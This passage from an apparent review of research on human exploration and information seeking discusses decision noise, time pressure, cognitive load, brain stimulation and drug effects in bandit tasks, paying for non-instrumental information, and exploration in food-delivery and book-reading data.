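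A weak point of the effort-saving explanation is that it has to assume people care less about a mistake on the first choice when more choices follow. In a [2 2] game, where both machines are equally informative, choosing the worse one loses the same number of points on average whether one choice remains or six. Switching later prevents further losses but doesn't recover the first one. A person who wants as many points as possible and dislikes effort should therefore take about as much care over the first choice in a long game as in a short one. The program is less careful in long games partly because the researchers scored it by its average payoff per free choice, which makes the first choice count for only a sixth of the score. People may judge their results in a similar way, or they may feel that a mistake matters less when they can put it right.

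The response times rule out the possibility that people saved effort by deciding sooner. Their decision thresholds should then have fallen a lot and their choices should have been faster, but the threshold fell by only 7 per cent and most choices were slower. People could still have saved attention by processing the payoffs less thoroughly, which would weaken the signal.

The experiments on learning noise provide better evidence for exploration. Participants who saw both payoffs could still correct a mistake in later choices, so they had the same reason to choose carelessly as the others. But they had no reason to explore, and the best model of their choices had no choice noise. This suggests that choice noise depends on having something to learn from choosing. Saving effort may matter more in learning, where Lee and colleagues explain imprecision as a way to spare limited mental resources.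 However, the learning-noise experiments used a different task with changing payoffs and did not compare long and short horizons.

As in the apple-picking experiment by Dubois and colleagues, participants in *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* earned less on the first choice of long games but more on average over all six choices. The paper attributes this to early exploration. But participants who were merely careless at the start would also learn from what they chose and could do better later, so earnings alone don't establish that explanation.

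The variability could also come from errors in working out the best choice, rather than from carelessness or a decision to be variable. Wang and Wilson point out that the best choice is harder to work out in long games, so people may make larger errors. Feng and colleagues suggest that the evidence people accumulate could consist of imagined futures, such as what they would do next if the other machine paid well. In a [2 2] game the best choice is still the machine with the higher average, but someone who decides by imagining a few possible games will sometimes choose the other one. This would explain why people are both slower and less accurate in long games, which is hard to explain if they are saving effort.

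An experiment could separate exploration from carelessness by telling participants that, in some long games, the computer will reveal both machines' true averages after the first free choice. That choice would then teach them nothing useful, but they would still have five more choices. The extra noise should disappear in those games if it serves exploration, but remain if it arises because people relax when they can correct a mistake. The experiment would not clearly separate exploration from difficulty in planning, because revealing the averages would also make planning easy.

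Varying the size of the rewards could help test whether the extra noise comes from saving effort. Multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies by ten both the points a person gives up by exploring and the points they can gain from what they learn, so someone who cares only about points has no reason to explore more or less. But careful comparison becomes more worthwhile, so noise that comes from saving effort should shrink as the stakes rise. Existing studies differ in whether they rewarded good performance. Phelps and colleagues paid everyone $20 an hour regardless of how they did, while Wang and Wilson let people leave sooner if they did well. Noise rose with the horizon under both arrangements, but only an experiment that varies the stakes within the same task could show whether it rises less when accuracy is worth more.

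## How do time pressure, mental load and brain interventions change exploration?

To learn what exploration depends on, researchers have hurried participants, given them digits to remember while they chose, and altered their brain activity with magnetic pulses, electric current or a drug. The first two methods reduce the time and attention available for careful choice.

If the extra noise in long games is a kind of lapse, time pressure and mental load should make choices noisier, because hurried or distracted people lapse more. But if people regulate their noise, raising it when they have many choices left or are very uncertain, they have to keep track of the horizon or their uncertainty. Time pressure and mental load should then weaken this adjustment, making choices in short and long games more alike. Directed exploration may need even more deliberation, because a person has to work out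 which option she knows less about and how much reward she would give up to learn about it. If so, time pressure and mental load should reduce her information bonus.

### Why more noise is not more random exploration

If someone's choices become noisier by the same amount in every kind of game, they are not exploring more, because the added noise does not depend on how useful information is. To show that strain increases random exploration, researchers would have to find that it strengthens the effect of the horizon or uncertainty on noise.

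The earlier participant has decision noise of 6 points in short games and 12 in long ones. If counting backwards while she chooses adds a separate, independent noise of 8 points, her total becomes √(6² + 8²) = 10 points in short games and √(12² + 8²) = 14.4 in long ones, because independent sources of noise combine roughly by their squares. The table compares this with two other possible effects of strain. The percentages show how often she picks a machine that looks 8 points worse when she knows both machines equally well.

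| Effect of strain | Noise in short games | Noise in long games | Picks the worse-looking machine (short / long) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 12 | 21% / 34% |
| Adds a separate noise of 8 | 10 | 14.4 | 31% / 36% |
| Halves the weight she gives to reward | 12 | 24 | 34% / 42% |
| Adds the noise and stops her adjusting to the horizon | 10 | 10 | 31% / 31% |

Her adjustment to the horizon changes only in the last row. In the second row, the added noise shrinks the gap between short and long games. In the third row, the gap doubles in points, but her noise is still twice as high in long games as in short ones. A researcher therefore needs games of both lengths, with and without strain, and should compare the ratio of noise in long games to noise in short games as well as the difference. A higher ratio under strain would be good evidence of more random exploration, since neither added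 noise nor a weaker response to reward can produce it.

### A 400-millisecond deadline

In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022) had 99 people play 40 rounds of a four-armed bandit task online, with 20 choices per round. Participants had unlimited time in half the rounds and 400 milliseconds per choice in the other half. If they were late, they earned nothing and saw the payoff they had missed, crossed out.

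Participants earned less under the deadline, and their odds of repeating the previous choice were 1.4 times as high. Their decision to repeat it also depended less on how much it had just paid. In some rounds all four arms had the same average payoff but differed in how much their payoffs varied. Participants chose the most variable arm more often when they had unlimited time, but this could reflect a liking for risk as well as an interest in information.

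To measure the separate influences, Wu and colleagues gave each arm a score and put the scores into a softmax rule:

score = α(m + βu) + γ × (1 if this was the last arm chosen, otherwise 0)

Here m is the arm's estimated payoff and u is the uncertainty about it, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. α measures how strongly m and u together influence choice, β is the bonus for uncertainty, and γ is the tendency to repeat the previous choice. Under the deadline, α fell from 9.21 to 7.31 and β from 0.26 to 0.16, while γ rose from 1.58 to 1.91. The 95 per cent interval for each change excluded zero.

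Because α multiplies both terms, the full weight on uncertainty is α times β, which fell from about 2.4 to 1.2. Time pressure therefore halved the influence of uncertainty but reduced the influence of estimated payoff by only a fifth. The tendency to repeat the previous choice also grew relative to the influence of value. With unlimited time, people were as likely to repeat their last choice as to switch to an equally uncertain arm when the last arm's estimated payoff was lower by 17 per cent of the payoff scale. With the deadline, this gap grew to 26 per cent.

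These results support the idea that directed exploration needs deliberation. With unlimited time, participants tended to try relatively uncertain arms around the third choice of a round, and this early tendency almost disappeared under the deadline. They also took longer to choose uncertain arms when time was unlimited. Wu and colleagues found that the deadline reduced this slowing, but participants could hardly slow down with only 400 milliseconds to choose.

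The result for random exploration is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues describe the fall in α as an increase in random exploration, but participants also repeated choices more often and spread them less evenly over the four arms, so some of the apparent noise may be habit. Every round had 20 choices, and the fitted rule doesn't let randomness depend on total uncertainty, so the experiment can't show whether people still adjust their decision noise when hurried.

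Response times suggest that the noise in choices made under time pressure differs from the noise in long games of the Horizon Task. Wu and colleagues found that a deadline lowered the amount of evidence people needed before choosing, whereas *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* reports that the main change in long games was a weaker signal.

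### Remembering digits while choosing

In *Should we control?*, Cogliati Dezza, Cleeremans and Alexander (2019) gave 25 students a memory task while they played games with three decks of cards. After six instructed choices, the students saw nine digits, which they had to remember while they chose freely. After each free choice, the screen showed one of the digits, and they had to give the one that followed it. On one day the digits came in a new random order in each game, and on another they always ran from 1 to 9. The students answered correctly 49 per cent of the time with random digits, well above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing, and 99 per cent of the time with ordered ones.

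In half the games, students had to draw four times from one deck, twice from another and never from the third. In the other half, they had to draw twice from each deck. The table shows their first free choices.

| First free choice | Ordered digits | Random digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unequal draws: the deck they had never tried | 47% | 34% |
| Unequal draws: the better-looking of the two they had tried | 40% | 46% |
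| Unequal draws: the worse-looking of the two | 13% | 20% |
| Equal draws: a deck that did not look best | 27% | 37% |

Students under mental load were less drawn to the unknown deck, which fits what happened under the deadline. They also took worse-looking known decks more often. When Cogliati Dezza and colleagues fitted a learning model with an information term, the weight on information fell under load (p = 0.039), but the softmax noise parameter didn't change (p = 0.937). They concluded that load had impaired people's use of information and had not made their choices more random, although taking worse-looking decks more often looks like a rise in noise.

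The games with equal draws count against that conclusion. In those games the information term is the same for every deck and cancels out, so a change in its weight can't explain why students took worse-looking decks 37 per cent of the time instead of 27. Simulations of the fitted model did not reproduce this rise. When Cogliati Dezza and colleagues added a weight on reward, simulated choices showed the rise, but the fitted weights did not differ reliably between the two days. They attributed this to having too few choices per person. More choices would not have helped, because doubling the softmax parameter and halving the weights on reward and information leaves every choice probability the same.

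Part of the rise may come from memory errors rather than from the decision itself. The payoffs disappeared from the screen after each draw, so students had to remember them while memorising nine digits. A student who lost track of the payoffs could pick a deck that had paid less because she remembered it as the best.

Students also didn't know how many free choices they would get in each game. Cogliati Dezza and colleagues acknowledge that, without comparing games with known long and short horizons, they can't tell whether random exploration increased or choices became more random in general.

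Otto and colleagues (2014) had found a related effect of load, which the dissertation *Belief-directed exploration in human decision-makers* also describes. In their task, participants who understood how payoffs changed could update their beliefs about an option without seeing its payoff change, and so could explore when those beliefs gave them a reason to. People mostly seemed to do this, but when they had a second task, their choices looked more like those of someone who responds only to observed payoffs and explores by chance. The finding supports the view that deliberate exploration takes mental effort. Like the digit experiment, though, it doesn't show that people adjust their randomness more under load, because choosing more randomly isn't evidence of that.

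Choices that look random under mental load may also follow a simple rule. In *Lose-Shift Responding in Humans Is Promoted by Increased Cognitive Load* (2018), eight people counted down from 999 in threes while they made choices, and eight others only made the choices. The people who counted switched more often after a loss, but were no more likely than the others to stay after a win. The groups were tiny. Switching after a loss is nearly the opposite of the repetition that Wu and colleagues saw under time pressure, so different kinds of strain may lead people to use different shortcuts.

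A more recent load experiment measured something further from exploration. In *Cognitive load and prefrontal neuromodulation shape exploration, risk-taking, and information seeking*, Singh, Dutt and Rao (2026) asked 60 adults to choose 50 times between about 3 sure points and a gamble with roughly a one-in-five chance of about 17 points. Participants could spend one point to see the exact chance of winning before they chose. Half of them also had to answer a trivia question before every choice. This half took longer to choose than the others (4.35 seconds against 3.27) and gambled less often (43 per cent against 51), but chose to see the odds about as often (p = 0.921).

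People can avoid a gamble without exploring less, and the information in this task had little value because the chance of winning was always between 18 and 22 per cent. For someone who had learned that it was about 20 per cent, seeing the exact figure would improve that choice by less than a tenth of a point on average, but they had to give up one point to see it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how load affects a search for useful information.

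None of these experiments compared known short and long horizons under mental load. Adding easy and hard digit tasks to the Horizon Task would allow this comparison, provided the payoffs stayed on the screen so that load could not make participants forget them.

### Magnetic pulses and electric current

Brain stimulation lets researchers target one region and see whether one kind of exploration changes without the other. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, targeted the right frontopolar cortex, a region that had been more active during exploratory choices in the four-machine experiment by Daw and colleagues. Twenty-five people played the Horizon Task in two sessions. In one, the researchers used magnetic pulses to inhibit this region. In the other, they aimed the pulses at the top of the head as a control.

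After frontopolar stimulation, participants chose the lesser-known machine less often in long games (p = 0.008, one-sided), but their choices in short games hardly changed. The fitted information bonus in long games fell by about 4.8 points. The increase in the bonus from short to long games was about 3.1 points smaller, with a 94 per cent probability under the model that stimulation had reduced it. Stimulation had no clear effect on noise in games of either length.

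This is useful evidence that directed exploration depends on something that random exploration needs less. But the effect on the horizon difference is only moderately certain, and with 25 people the experiment could have missed a real change in noise. A shift in participants' starting guesses about payoffs can't explain the smaller bonus, because the bonus still fell in long games whichever way those guesses moved.

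Timokhov, Timashkov and Zinchenko (2025), in *No effect of preliminarily simulated cathodal HD-tDCS on the frontopolar cortex*, stimulated the same part of the brain with a weak electric current and found no effect on exploration. Current and magnetic pulses act on the brain differently, so this is not a direct failure to replicate the frontopolar result, but it does mean that result needs to be repeated with the original method and more people.

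Singh and colleagues also applied electric current over the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. People who received it gambled on 59 per cent of choices, compared with 34 per cent after a sham procedure. That difference is nearly four times the spread between people within each group, which is hard to believe for a method whose effects vary so much between experiments. Each combination of current and trivia had only 15 people, and the experimenter knew who had received real current. The current also changed the apparent effect of mental load. With the sham procedure, people who answered trivia paid for information less often than those who didn't (22 per cent against 30), but with real current they paid more often (35 per cent against 28).

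### A drug that raises noradrenaline

*The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* tested whether a drug could change random exploration without changing directed exploration. Atomoxetine raises noradrenaline levels in the cortex by blocking its reuptake. According to one theory, moderate levels of noradrenaline keep people on task, while high levels make their choices noisier so that they try other things. The researchers therefore expected the drug to increase noise in long games. Twenty-two people took atomoxetine on one occasion and a placebo on another, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which.

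Atomoxetine had no detectable effect on the information bonus (p = 0.60). Noise rose less with the horizon on atomoxetine than on placebo (p < 0.01), the opposite of the expected effect.

| Games | Treatment | 1 free choice | 6 free choices | 11 free choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [2 2] | Placebo | 4.2 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| [2 2] | Atomoxetine | 4.4 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| [1 3] | Placebo | 5.2 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
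| [1 3] | Atomoxetine | 6.2 | 7.6 | 8.7 |

In [2 2] games, the drug reduced the rise in noise only when people had 11 free choices. Between one and six free choices, noise rose slightly more on the drug. In [1 3] games, the drug reduced the rise at both longer horizons. Part of the reduction comes from higher noise on the drug when people had only one choice left, although that increase was not significant (p = 0.07). A general increase in noise can't fully explain the reduction, because it would have raised noise in long games too, and noise there was lower on the drug in three of the four comparisons. The result suggests that noradrenaline affects how people adjust to the horizon, but it is too uneven to show how.

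Other drug experiments don't clarify noradrenaline's role. An earlier experiment with reboxetine, which also blocks the reuptake of noradrenaline, found no effect on exploration in two tasks. If noradrenaline simply made people more random, raising its level should have the opposite effect to propranolol, which blocks noradrenaline and reduced choices of the low-value tree in Dubois and colleagues' apple-picking task. The atomoxetine researchers suggest that the relationship may not be linear, and that the drug may have moved some people towards the noradrenaline level at which they focus best. That could be true, but unless researchers also measure each person's starting level, this explanation would fit a change in either direction.

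### Impatience

Exploring gives up reward now for reward later, so patient people might be expected to do more of it. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* tested this in 82 students. They answered 27 questions of the form "$11 today or $30 in 7 days?" and played the Horizon Task. From the answers, the researchers estimated how steeply each student discounts delayed money, using the formula

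V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D the delay in days, V what the delayed amount is worth to the student now, and k her discount rate. Students with a higher k showed less directed exploration (r = −0.30, p = 0.007), while their random exploration was no different (r = 0.04).

The first correlation is in the direction the theory predicts, but it came from short games rather than long ones. Impatient students should have avoided the lesser-known machine in long games, where learning about it can help later choices, but impatience was unrelated to choosing it in those games (r = −0.01). They chose it more often in short games (r = 0.35), where learning about it had no later benefit, and this made their increase from short to long games smaller. The researchers suggest that impatient people also like risk, which would attract them to the lesser-known machine in both short and long games,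 and that less directed exploration cancels this attraction in long games. They did not measure attitudes to risk.

Discounting itself could hardly have affected choices within a game. The average discount rate (k) was about 0.03 per day, so 100 points a minute from now would be worth 99.998 points now. If impatience affects exploration in this task, it must do so through some other trait correlated with it.

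Among the same students, those who discounted more steeply chose the worse-looking machine more often in long [2 2] games (r = 0.27) and probably in short ones too (r = 0.22, p = 0.052). Comparing the two game lengths shows that these students were noisier in general and did not adjust more to the horizon. With the long games alone, their noise would have looked like greater random exploration.

The near-zero correlation with random exploration is weak evidence against a relationship. If the measure was as unreliable as in the retest by Witte and colleagues, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.16, which would usually not be statistically significant in a sample of 82. They also found no link between exploration and questionnaires on personality or psychiatric symptoms in their larger sample, so the correlation between impatience and directed exploration needs replication.

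## Do people seek information they cannot use?

In a one-choice game of the Horizon Task, a participant who picks the machine she knows less about learns something she can never use. She may want to know what it pays, but she also receives the payoff, so she may instead like risk or expect the machine to pay well. To test whether people want information for its own sake, researchers offer it separately from any payoff and see what people give up to get it.

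### What information is worth to someone who only wants reward

Instrumental information is information that can improve a later choice. Its value is the amount by which it raises the reward a person can expect from the choices she has left. For someone with one choice left,

value of information = E[max Q(a | s)] − max Q(a)

where Q(a) is the payoff she now expects from option a, and Q(a | s) is the payoff she will expect after learning s. "Max" takes the best option, and E averages over everything she might learn.

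In the earlier choice, one arm gives a sure 6 points, and the unknown arm always gives 2 or always gives 8, with even odds. Suppose she can look at the unknown arm without using up a choice. With one choice left and no look, she takes the sure 6. After a look, she gets 8 half the time and 6 the other half, or 7 on average, so the look is worth 1 point.

| Choices left | Best average total without the look | With the look | Value of the look |
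| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| 6 | 40 | 42 | 2 |

The value stops rising at 2 points because she can also find out what the unknown arm gives by choosing it. If it gives 2, she earns 4 points less than she would have if she had already known, and if it gives 8, she earns the same.

A look can be worthless even when she has choices left. If the sure arm gave 9 points, she would choose it whatever the look revealed. Information is therefore non-instrumental when a person has no choices left or would make the same choice whatever she learned. Someone who only wants reward should not give up any of it for such information. She should also never turn down free information, since she can always ignore it.

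### Paying for news that changes nothing

In *Paying for confidence*, Eliaz and Schotter (2010) gave people a choice they could not improve by learning more. A computer put $20 in box A or box B, and participants won it if they picked the right box. A coin flip set the probability that the money was in box A. In one version, this probability was 100 per cent for heads and 60 per cent for tails. Box A was the better choice either way, but participants could pay to see the coin before choosing.

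Of 23 people, 78 per cent agreed to pay $0.50, 43 per cent $2 and 35 per cent $4. All of them then chose box A. Some may not have worked out that the coin made no difference, so Eliaz and Schotter asked a second group to say first which box they would choose after heads and after tails. In that group, 11 of 21 still agreed to pay $0.50. The drop from 78 to 52 per cent suggests that confusion explains some of the demand, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.073).

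A third group could buy the same information only after choosing a box, and just one of 21 participants paid $0.50 for it. Eliaz and Schotter conclude that people pay to feel confident while making a decision, and that they don't value early news for its own sake. But participants learned whether they had won right after choosing, so the information would have reached them only moments before the result. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who face a longer wait.

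In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) gave participants lotteries with an even chance of winning 20 cents. The lotteries involved no decision for participants to feel confident about. While participants waited for each result, they watched five cards turn over, one every three seconds. They could choose a set of cards in which a black majority meant a win and a red majority a loss, or a set that revealed nothing. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the researchers deducted only from wins.

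The 40 participants in the first experiment chose the informative cards on 44 per cent of trials. The cards were free on a quarter of trials, so even if participants took every free one, they must also have paid for them on at least about a quarter of the remaining trials. They gave up 2.9 per cent of their available winnings, or roughly 30 cents each in an hour, compared with about 11 per cent for someone who always chose the informative cards. Their preference for these cards showed no sign of fading over the session. A second experiment with 40 other people gave almost the same figures.

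In some experiments, people accepted physical effort or pain, not just the loss of small sums of money, for information they could not use. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information*, by Goh, Bennett and colleagues, participants exerted physical effort to get such information. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants could accept pain to learn the result of a coin-flip lottery early, and they accepted even high pain on nearly half of the trials.

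People differ a great deal in how much they want to know. Eliaz and Schotter offered another 24 people the same $0.50 purchase 20 times. Half never bought, while the others bought about as often at the end as at the start. Overall, people bought a third of the time, and no more often in the first five rounds. This taste may therefore be less common than it appeared in the first group, where 78 per cent agreed to pay.

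### Anticipation or uncertainty?

People may want good news early because they enjoy looking forward to a reward. However, early bad news gives them longer to dread a loss, so for a fair lottery the enjoyment and the dread could cancel out. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* describes a proposal that avoids this problem by having the surprise of the news add to the value of anticipation. Another explanation is that uncertainty is unpleasant and people pay to end it. Embrey, Liew and colleagues, in *Do you want to know a secret?*, point out that the anticipation and uncertainty explanations make similar predictions when the wait is short.

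One experiment tested whether people seek information to reduce uncertainty or to savour a large prize. It offered 257 people two lotteries that both paid out, and let them learn only one of the prizes in advance. They saw the average prize and the range of prizes for each lottery, and would receive the sum of the two prizes whatever they asked to see. Someone who only wanted to reduce uncertainty about her total should always look at the lottery with the wider range, even if its average prize is lower. Someone who wanted to savour a large prize should look at the lottery with the higher average.

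About half of the people were drawn to both the wider range and the higher average. Another 17 per cent responded only to the range, 18 per cent responded only to the average, and 5 per cent showed no consistent preference. When 140 of them did the same task with losses, they tended to look at the lottery with the smaller expected loss, as if to avoid dwelling on the larger one. This tendency was weaker than the one for gains and was not reliable among people who did the loss task first. People did not have to give up points to look in these tasks. In a separate test, 90 people did have to give up points for early news, and they were willing to give up only a few.

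Other experiments also find that both motives matter. *Curiosity or savouring?* varied how uncertain a lottery was separately from whether it offered gains or losses, and both affected how much people wanted to know the result. In *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, people had a stronger desire to know the outcome when it was good and when it was more probable. If they had been motivated only by a dislike of uncertainty, that desire should have been strongest when the odds were even.

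Bennett and colleagues favour a dislike of uncertainty as the explanation. Their model applies a penalty while a person remains uncertain, and it explained the choices of 37 of the 40 participants better than a model based on reward alone. But the reward-only model gives information no value of its own, so this comparison can't show why people want information. The researchers note that a bonus for gaining information would predict the same choices.

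Their second experiment is some evidence against the idea that every second of uncertainty is unpleasant. The cards took one, three or five seconds each, so the whole wait lasted from 6 to 30 seconds. Informative cards spared people more seconds of uncertainty when the cards were slow, yet people chose them slightly less often. They may have cared more about learning something soon than about how long they would otherwise have been uncertain.

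### Curiosity and habit

People also want information that will not affect what they receive. *The demand for and avoidance of information* describes curiosity as a desire to fill information gaps, specific unanswered questions that have caught a person's attention. On this account, a lottery creates a question, and people want the answer whether or not it is good news.

A finished gamble is a better test of curiosity than one still to pay out, because people can no longer look forward to the result. In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, participants pumped up a balloon for money and had to stop before it burst. Afterwards they could spend time finding out how far they could have pumped it. They did so on 52 per cent of trials when they had banked their winnings and 40 per cent when the balloon had burst. This information has no use if one balloon's limit reveals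 nothing about the next. Regret may matter as well as curiosity, since people who had banked their money wanted to know more often when each pump was worth more.

Another possible explanation, given in *Metacognition of curiosity*, is that people acquire a desire for useless information, through evolution or during their own development, because information is generally useful. Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov (2026), in *Why do we seek information about the future?*, found that the values people and animals place on such information closely match what would help them solve problems in natural environments. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* lists experiments in which mammals and birds preferred informative signals they could not act on, and Thau (2026), in *Wouldn’t you like to know?*, reports that mice will give up a reward for information.

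*Understanding the value of a forecast using an online game* reports that players bought forecasts about 60 per cent of the time when the price equalled the forecast's value. The paper suggests that people may buy out of habit or because they think gathering information is good. But a player who cares only about money has no reason to prefer buying or refusing at that price, so the 60 per cent rate is weak evidence that players overvalue forecasts.

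The habit explanation is about where a taste came from, so it can be true alongside any of the others. A person may enjoy anticipation, or dislike uncertainty, because her ancestors did better when they found things out. Habit is a rival explanation only if she buys the information automatically and would stop once she noticed that it was useless. That description doesn't fit well with the people who kept buying through 20 identical rounds, or with the participant who told Eliaz and Schotter that "what I bought was a sense of security" while granting that this security might be unnecessary.

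### When people would rather not know

People sometimes refuse free information, even when it could help them. Someone may put off a medical test because she dreads the result, even though an early diagnosis would improve her treatment. *The demand for and avoidance of information* uses the same mechanism to explain why people avoid bad news and seek good news. Knowing something for certain affects people's feelings more than suspecting it, so they ask about things they like thinking about and avoid the rest. *People adaptively use information to improve their internal states and external outcomes* similarly predicts that people will buy information when they expect it to make them feel better, reduce their uncertainty or help them act. The first and third motives conflict when useful news is likely to be bad.

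People can also avoid information as a form of self-control. A person on a diet may choose not to find out what snacks are in the office kitchen because she expects the information to change her choice in a way she would regret.

Neither dread nor temptation can explain the avoidance found in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, in which 194 people learned about decks of cards. Each round had four tables with two decks on each, and every deck had its own mix of two colours, such as orange and blue. On each turn, participants chose between two of the tables and turned over a card from a deck on the table they chose. Participants earned nothing for turning over cards. After at least ten turns, the round ended without warning and a test began. The computer named one of the colours, and participants earned $0.25 for each table at which they correctly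 picked the deck with more of that colour.

This information is useful, but people don't have to give up reward to get it, so researchers can study what people choose to learn about without a competing payoff. Participants generally chose the table where they were less sure which deck was which. They tended to return to tables they had already sampled more, because the decks there were hard to tell apart. A count of past observations, like the one in the Horizon Task, can therefore be a poor measure of what a person still has to learn.

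On about 22 per cent of turns, when participants knew very little about either table, they instead chose the one they knew better. The estimated switching point was 1.28 nats of combined uncertainty, compared with a maximum of 1.39 for someone who knew nothing about either table. For a perfect learner equally uncertain about both tables, 1.28 nats means being about 66 per cent sure of the right answer at each.

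This pattern led the researchers to suggest that people avoid uncertainty to save mental effort. Better learners were more likely to show it. But among people who were equally drawn to uncertainty in general, those who avoided it more when uncertainty was high did worse on the test. The avoidance therefore seems to have hurt their performance, even if it made the task more manageable. The pattern also means that someone may avoid an unfamiliar option because she has too much to learn at once, even if she doesn't dislike it or fear what she would find out.

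### Removing every later use

Because the card-deck task ended in a paid test, it can't show how much people would have sampled out of curiosity alone. To separate curiosity from the wish to choose better later, an experimenter has to remove every later use of the information and see how much seeking remains. The one-choice games of the Horizon Task do this for choices between machines. The same method works when people can spend points on information. Suppose someone will spend up to 3 points to look at an unknown machine when she has two choices left, and up to 1 point when she has none. She then values the information at 1 point for its own sake and at 2 more points for its use in her later choices.

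Artemov and Pan (2026), in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*, used prices in this way. Participants played students choosing between two schools. School A paid 30 Australian dollars but might not have a place for them. School B had room for everyone and paid either 40 or 10 dollars, with even odds, and a student could pay to find out which before choosing. For a student who only wants to maximize her average earnings, this information is worth 5 dollars times her chance of a place at School A. If she is certain of a place, she earns 30 dollars without the information and an average of 35 with it. If she has no chance, she will go to School B whatever she learns.

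About 17 per cent of participants still offered to pay for information when they had no chance of a place at School A and so could not use it. This is a much smaller share than in the card lotteries, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Participants who offered more for useless information also offered more for useful information, by about 44 cents for each extra dollar. If curiosity simply added to the value of using the information, we would expect a full dollar. Errors in measuring curiosity would reduce the figure, but people may also care less about satisfying their curiosity when they have a decision to think about. Subtracting a person's offer for useless information from her offer for useful information therefore only approximates the value she places on using it.

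People can value information for its own sake without buying too much of it overall. On average, Artemov and Pan's participants offered less for information than it was worth in helping them choose.

The motives are harder to separate when people can still use what they learn. In their 2017 experiment, Cogliati Dezza and colleagues used three decks and an unknown number of free choices, as they later did in the digit experiment. When the decks paid the same on average, people chose the one they had never seen 68 per cent of the time. The researchers argued that a general liking for uncertainty should also make people prefer a deck they had seen twice to one they had seen four times, but people showed no such preference. This is evidence against a liking that grows steadily with uncertainty. However, people who are curious only about decks they have never seen would behave the same way, and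 only games with a known last choice could rule this out.

A measure of people's taste for information they cannot use may not apply outside the setting where it was taken. In *The non-unitary nature of information preference*, Liew, Embrey and Newell (2023) argue that information preference is not a single trait. In their experiment with two lotteries, people's preferences were fairly consistent between gains and losses, but questionnaires on personality and curiosity did not predict what people wanted to know about gains.

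### Wanting to know as a preference

The two motives can produce the same behaviour for a long time, even though they reflect different desires. If the woman in the restaurant example tries unfamiliar places only to find a good one, she has no reason to do so on her last night. And if a friend who knew her tastes perfectly told her where to eat, she would lose nothing by never finding out what the other places were like.

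A traveler who likes finding things out may try a new restaurant on her last night and be glad she did, even if the meal is worse. Returning to a restaurant she already likes would get her a better dinner but leave her curious. She wanted to know what the new place was like, so her choice was neither a mistake nor a sign that she expected a better meal. Once she knows, she may not want to go back.

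According to *The availability of non-instrumental information increases risky decision-making*, people choose riskier options when they can expect information about the outcome, even though it arrives too late to help them choose. An observer who ignored this would overestimate how much they like risk. Offering the same gambles with and without the information would show how much of their apparent liking for risk comes from wanting to know the outcome.

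## Do people explore in this way when they shop, read and listen to music?

Food delivery apps and supermarket loyalty cards record far more choices than any laboratory could, and those choices are about food people buy for themselves. But the records leave out most of what experimenters control in the Horizon Task: what customers already knew, which options they looked at and how long they expected to go on choosing. *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures* describes measuring exploration outside the laboratory as a major challenge. Researchers have mostly responded by looking for patterns in the records that exploration should produce.

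Suppose the woman in the new city orders her dinners through an app. If she is trying restaurants to find good ones, she should order from new places often in her first weeks and less often once she has some favourites. After a bad meal, she should order from somewhere else. A good Thai meal should make her think better of other Thai restaurants, including ones she has never tried. And when two untried restaurants look equally good, she should tend to choose the one she is less sure about.

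The first three patterns show that she learns, but she could produce them without exploring. Someone who always ordered from the restaurant they currently expected to be best would also leave after a bad meal, generalise from a good one and stop switching once a restaurant kept matching their estimate. Only a preference for restaurants she is uncertain about, as under a UCB rule, would distinguish her from that person. This preference is also the hardest pattern to measure, because no app records how uncertain a customer is.

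### Food orders and books

In *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice*, Schulz and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,613,967 orders that 195,333 customers placed with an online food delivery service, or about eight orders each. They concluded that customers generalise from what they have tried and direct their exploration towards uncertain options. To compare models of choice, they needed to know which restaurants a customer had considered and turned down. The data don't contain this, so they compared each choice with an artificial option that had average features.

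Gong, Boorman and colleagues (2026), in *Individual curiosity modulates exploration in sequential book selection*, used the same method on 2,083,630 Amazon ratings from 35,478 readers. A language model turned each book's synopsis into a list of 384 numbers, and the distance between two lists measured how different the books were. People rarely buy the same book twice, so the researchers measured exploration by the distance between each reader's consecutive books. In a separate experiment, they showed 245 people a grid of 225 books, with similar books close together. Each person picked 15 books, one at a time, and rated how much they enjoyed each synopsis after reading it.

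In both data sets, people made smaller moves after a book they had rated highly, and their ratings rose as they read more. Their moves also became clearly smaller over the experiment's 15 picks from a grid (a standardised coefficient of −0.195), but barely smaller over dozens of real books on Amazon (−0.009). The Amazon trend turned very slightly upwards when the researchers also took account of the previous move, the previous rating and other people's ratings of the next book, so there is little sign that people on Amazon explored less as they read more.

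Gong and colleagues measured uncertainty using ratings from the review site Goodreads. They treated a book as more uncertain if it had few ratings or if its ratings varied a lot. On Amazon, longer moves tended to end at books with fewer ratings (−0.053) and more varied ones (0.026). These effects are tiny, and they could arise even if readers weren't seeking uncertainty. A reader who follows a bestselling series makes short moves between books with thousands of ratings. When she leaves the series for any reason, she will tend to make a longer move to a less popular book. Goodreads ratings also reflect how uncertain a stranger would be about a book, whereas the reader may feel quite sure about an obscure novel by her favourite author.

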